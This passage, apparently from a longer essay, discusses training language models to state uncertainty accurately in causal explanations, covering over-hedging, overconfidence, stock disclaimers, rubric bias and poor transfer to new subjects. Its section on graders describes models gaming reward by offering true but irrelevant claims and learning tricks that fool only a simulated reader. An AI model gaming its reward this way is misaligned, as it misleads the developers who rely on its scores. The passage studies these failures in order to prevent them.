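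For explanations, one principle might be "Mark any causal link that no source supports as a guess." Suppose that the model has a weather report and one resident's complaint, and writes:

> The town flooded because the council had neglected its drains.

After checking the draft against the principle, it could write:

> The town flooded after 90 millimetres of rain fell in three hours. One resident blames blocked drains, but nobody has inspected them yet.

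Using principles in this way to improve causal explanations is also a proposal. The model can correct only the errors it detects, so developers should give it the sources when it criticises the draft. They should also check that the revisions remove unsupported causes and don't just add hedges.

### What can go wrong

A model may learn to hedge on everything, including settled questions such as why the southern states seceded before the American Civil War. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared rewards for forecasting and found that adding accuracy to the Brier score worked better than the Brier score alone. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions instead. Including settled questions in training should also help.

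*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes can instead push predictions towards 0% or 100%. Stopping the training earlier is one remedy.

Overconfidence may do more lasting harm to readers than underconfidence. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people saw five miscalibrated answers among their first 20, followed by 30 well-calibrated ones. In those last 30 rounds, people who had seen overconfident answers made the right choice about whether to rely on the AI 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people who had seen underconfident ones. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that developers should correct overconfidence first.

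Stock disclaimers are a different problem from excessive hedging. A model may hedge at the right times but always with the same phrase, because reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety and the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition. Developers can detect this by counting repeated phrases across answers. The rewriting step in the 2026 method helped, and human raters strongly preferred its hedges to those of an earlier method. But varied disclaimers can still be uninformative, so developers should also reward the model for stating exactly what is unknown.

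Models can also learn to exploit the grader. Liu and Wang added a relevance check because their model could otherwise earn rewards for true statements that didn't answer the question. They also subtracted 0.6 points per claim to discourage long lists, so a correct claim gained 0.4 points and a wrong one lost 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raised the expected score only if the claim was more than 60% likely to be right. In a causal explanation, that rule would discourage the model from mentioning the second most likely cause if it had a 30% chance of being right. The grader should instead check whether the stated probability is accurate.

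When this problem occurs, the automatic grader's scores usually keep rising while specialists' ratings do not. Band and colleagues limited how far their model could drift from its earlier behaviour, to keep it from learning tricks that worked only on the simulated reader. Developers can also have specialists regularly grade a sample not used in training.

Another option is to repair the grader. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The reward models then scored direct wording higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they could not. But such repairs can overcorrect. Several newer reward models, built to avoid favouring long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A grader with that bias would penalise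 answers that explain competing hypotheses properly.

A specialist rubric can also teach a model its author's opinions. Suppose a historian puts the chance that German leaders wanted a European war at 90%, and the reward falls with the squared distance from that figure. The model then does best by saying 90%, whatever the documents suggest. To detect this, developers could train two copies of the model with rubrics from historians who disagree, then ask both about events that neither rubric covers. If each copy favours the school of the historian who wrote its rubric, the rubrics have taught opinions as well as good practice. Historians from rival schools should therefore write the rubric together and award points only for things they all accept, which can include an accurate description of their disagreements.

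Good calibration on familiar subjects may also fail to carry over to new ones. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on questions like those in its training but 0.21 on other subjects. That was still a large error, though much smaller than the 0.46 of the version rewarded only for correctness. In a related experiment on mathematics, they first showed worked examples of uncertainty analysis to the model. This improved its calibration on new subjects but lowered its accuracy on them from 51% to 44%.

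Developers can find such failures by keeping whole subjects out of training. If they train a model on air accidents, for example, they should test it on blackouts and market falls. Training on a wider range of events may help. A model tested only on accidents should avoid giving precise probabilities for the causes of a war.
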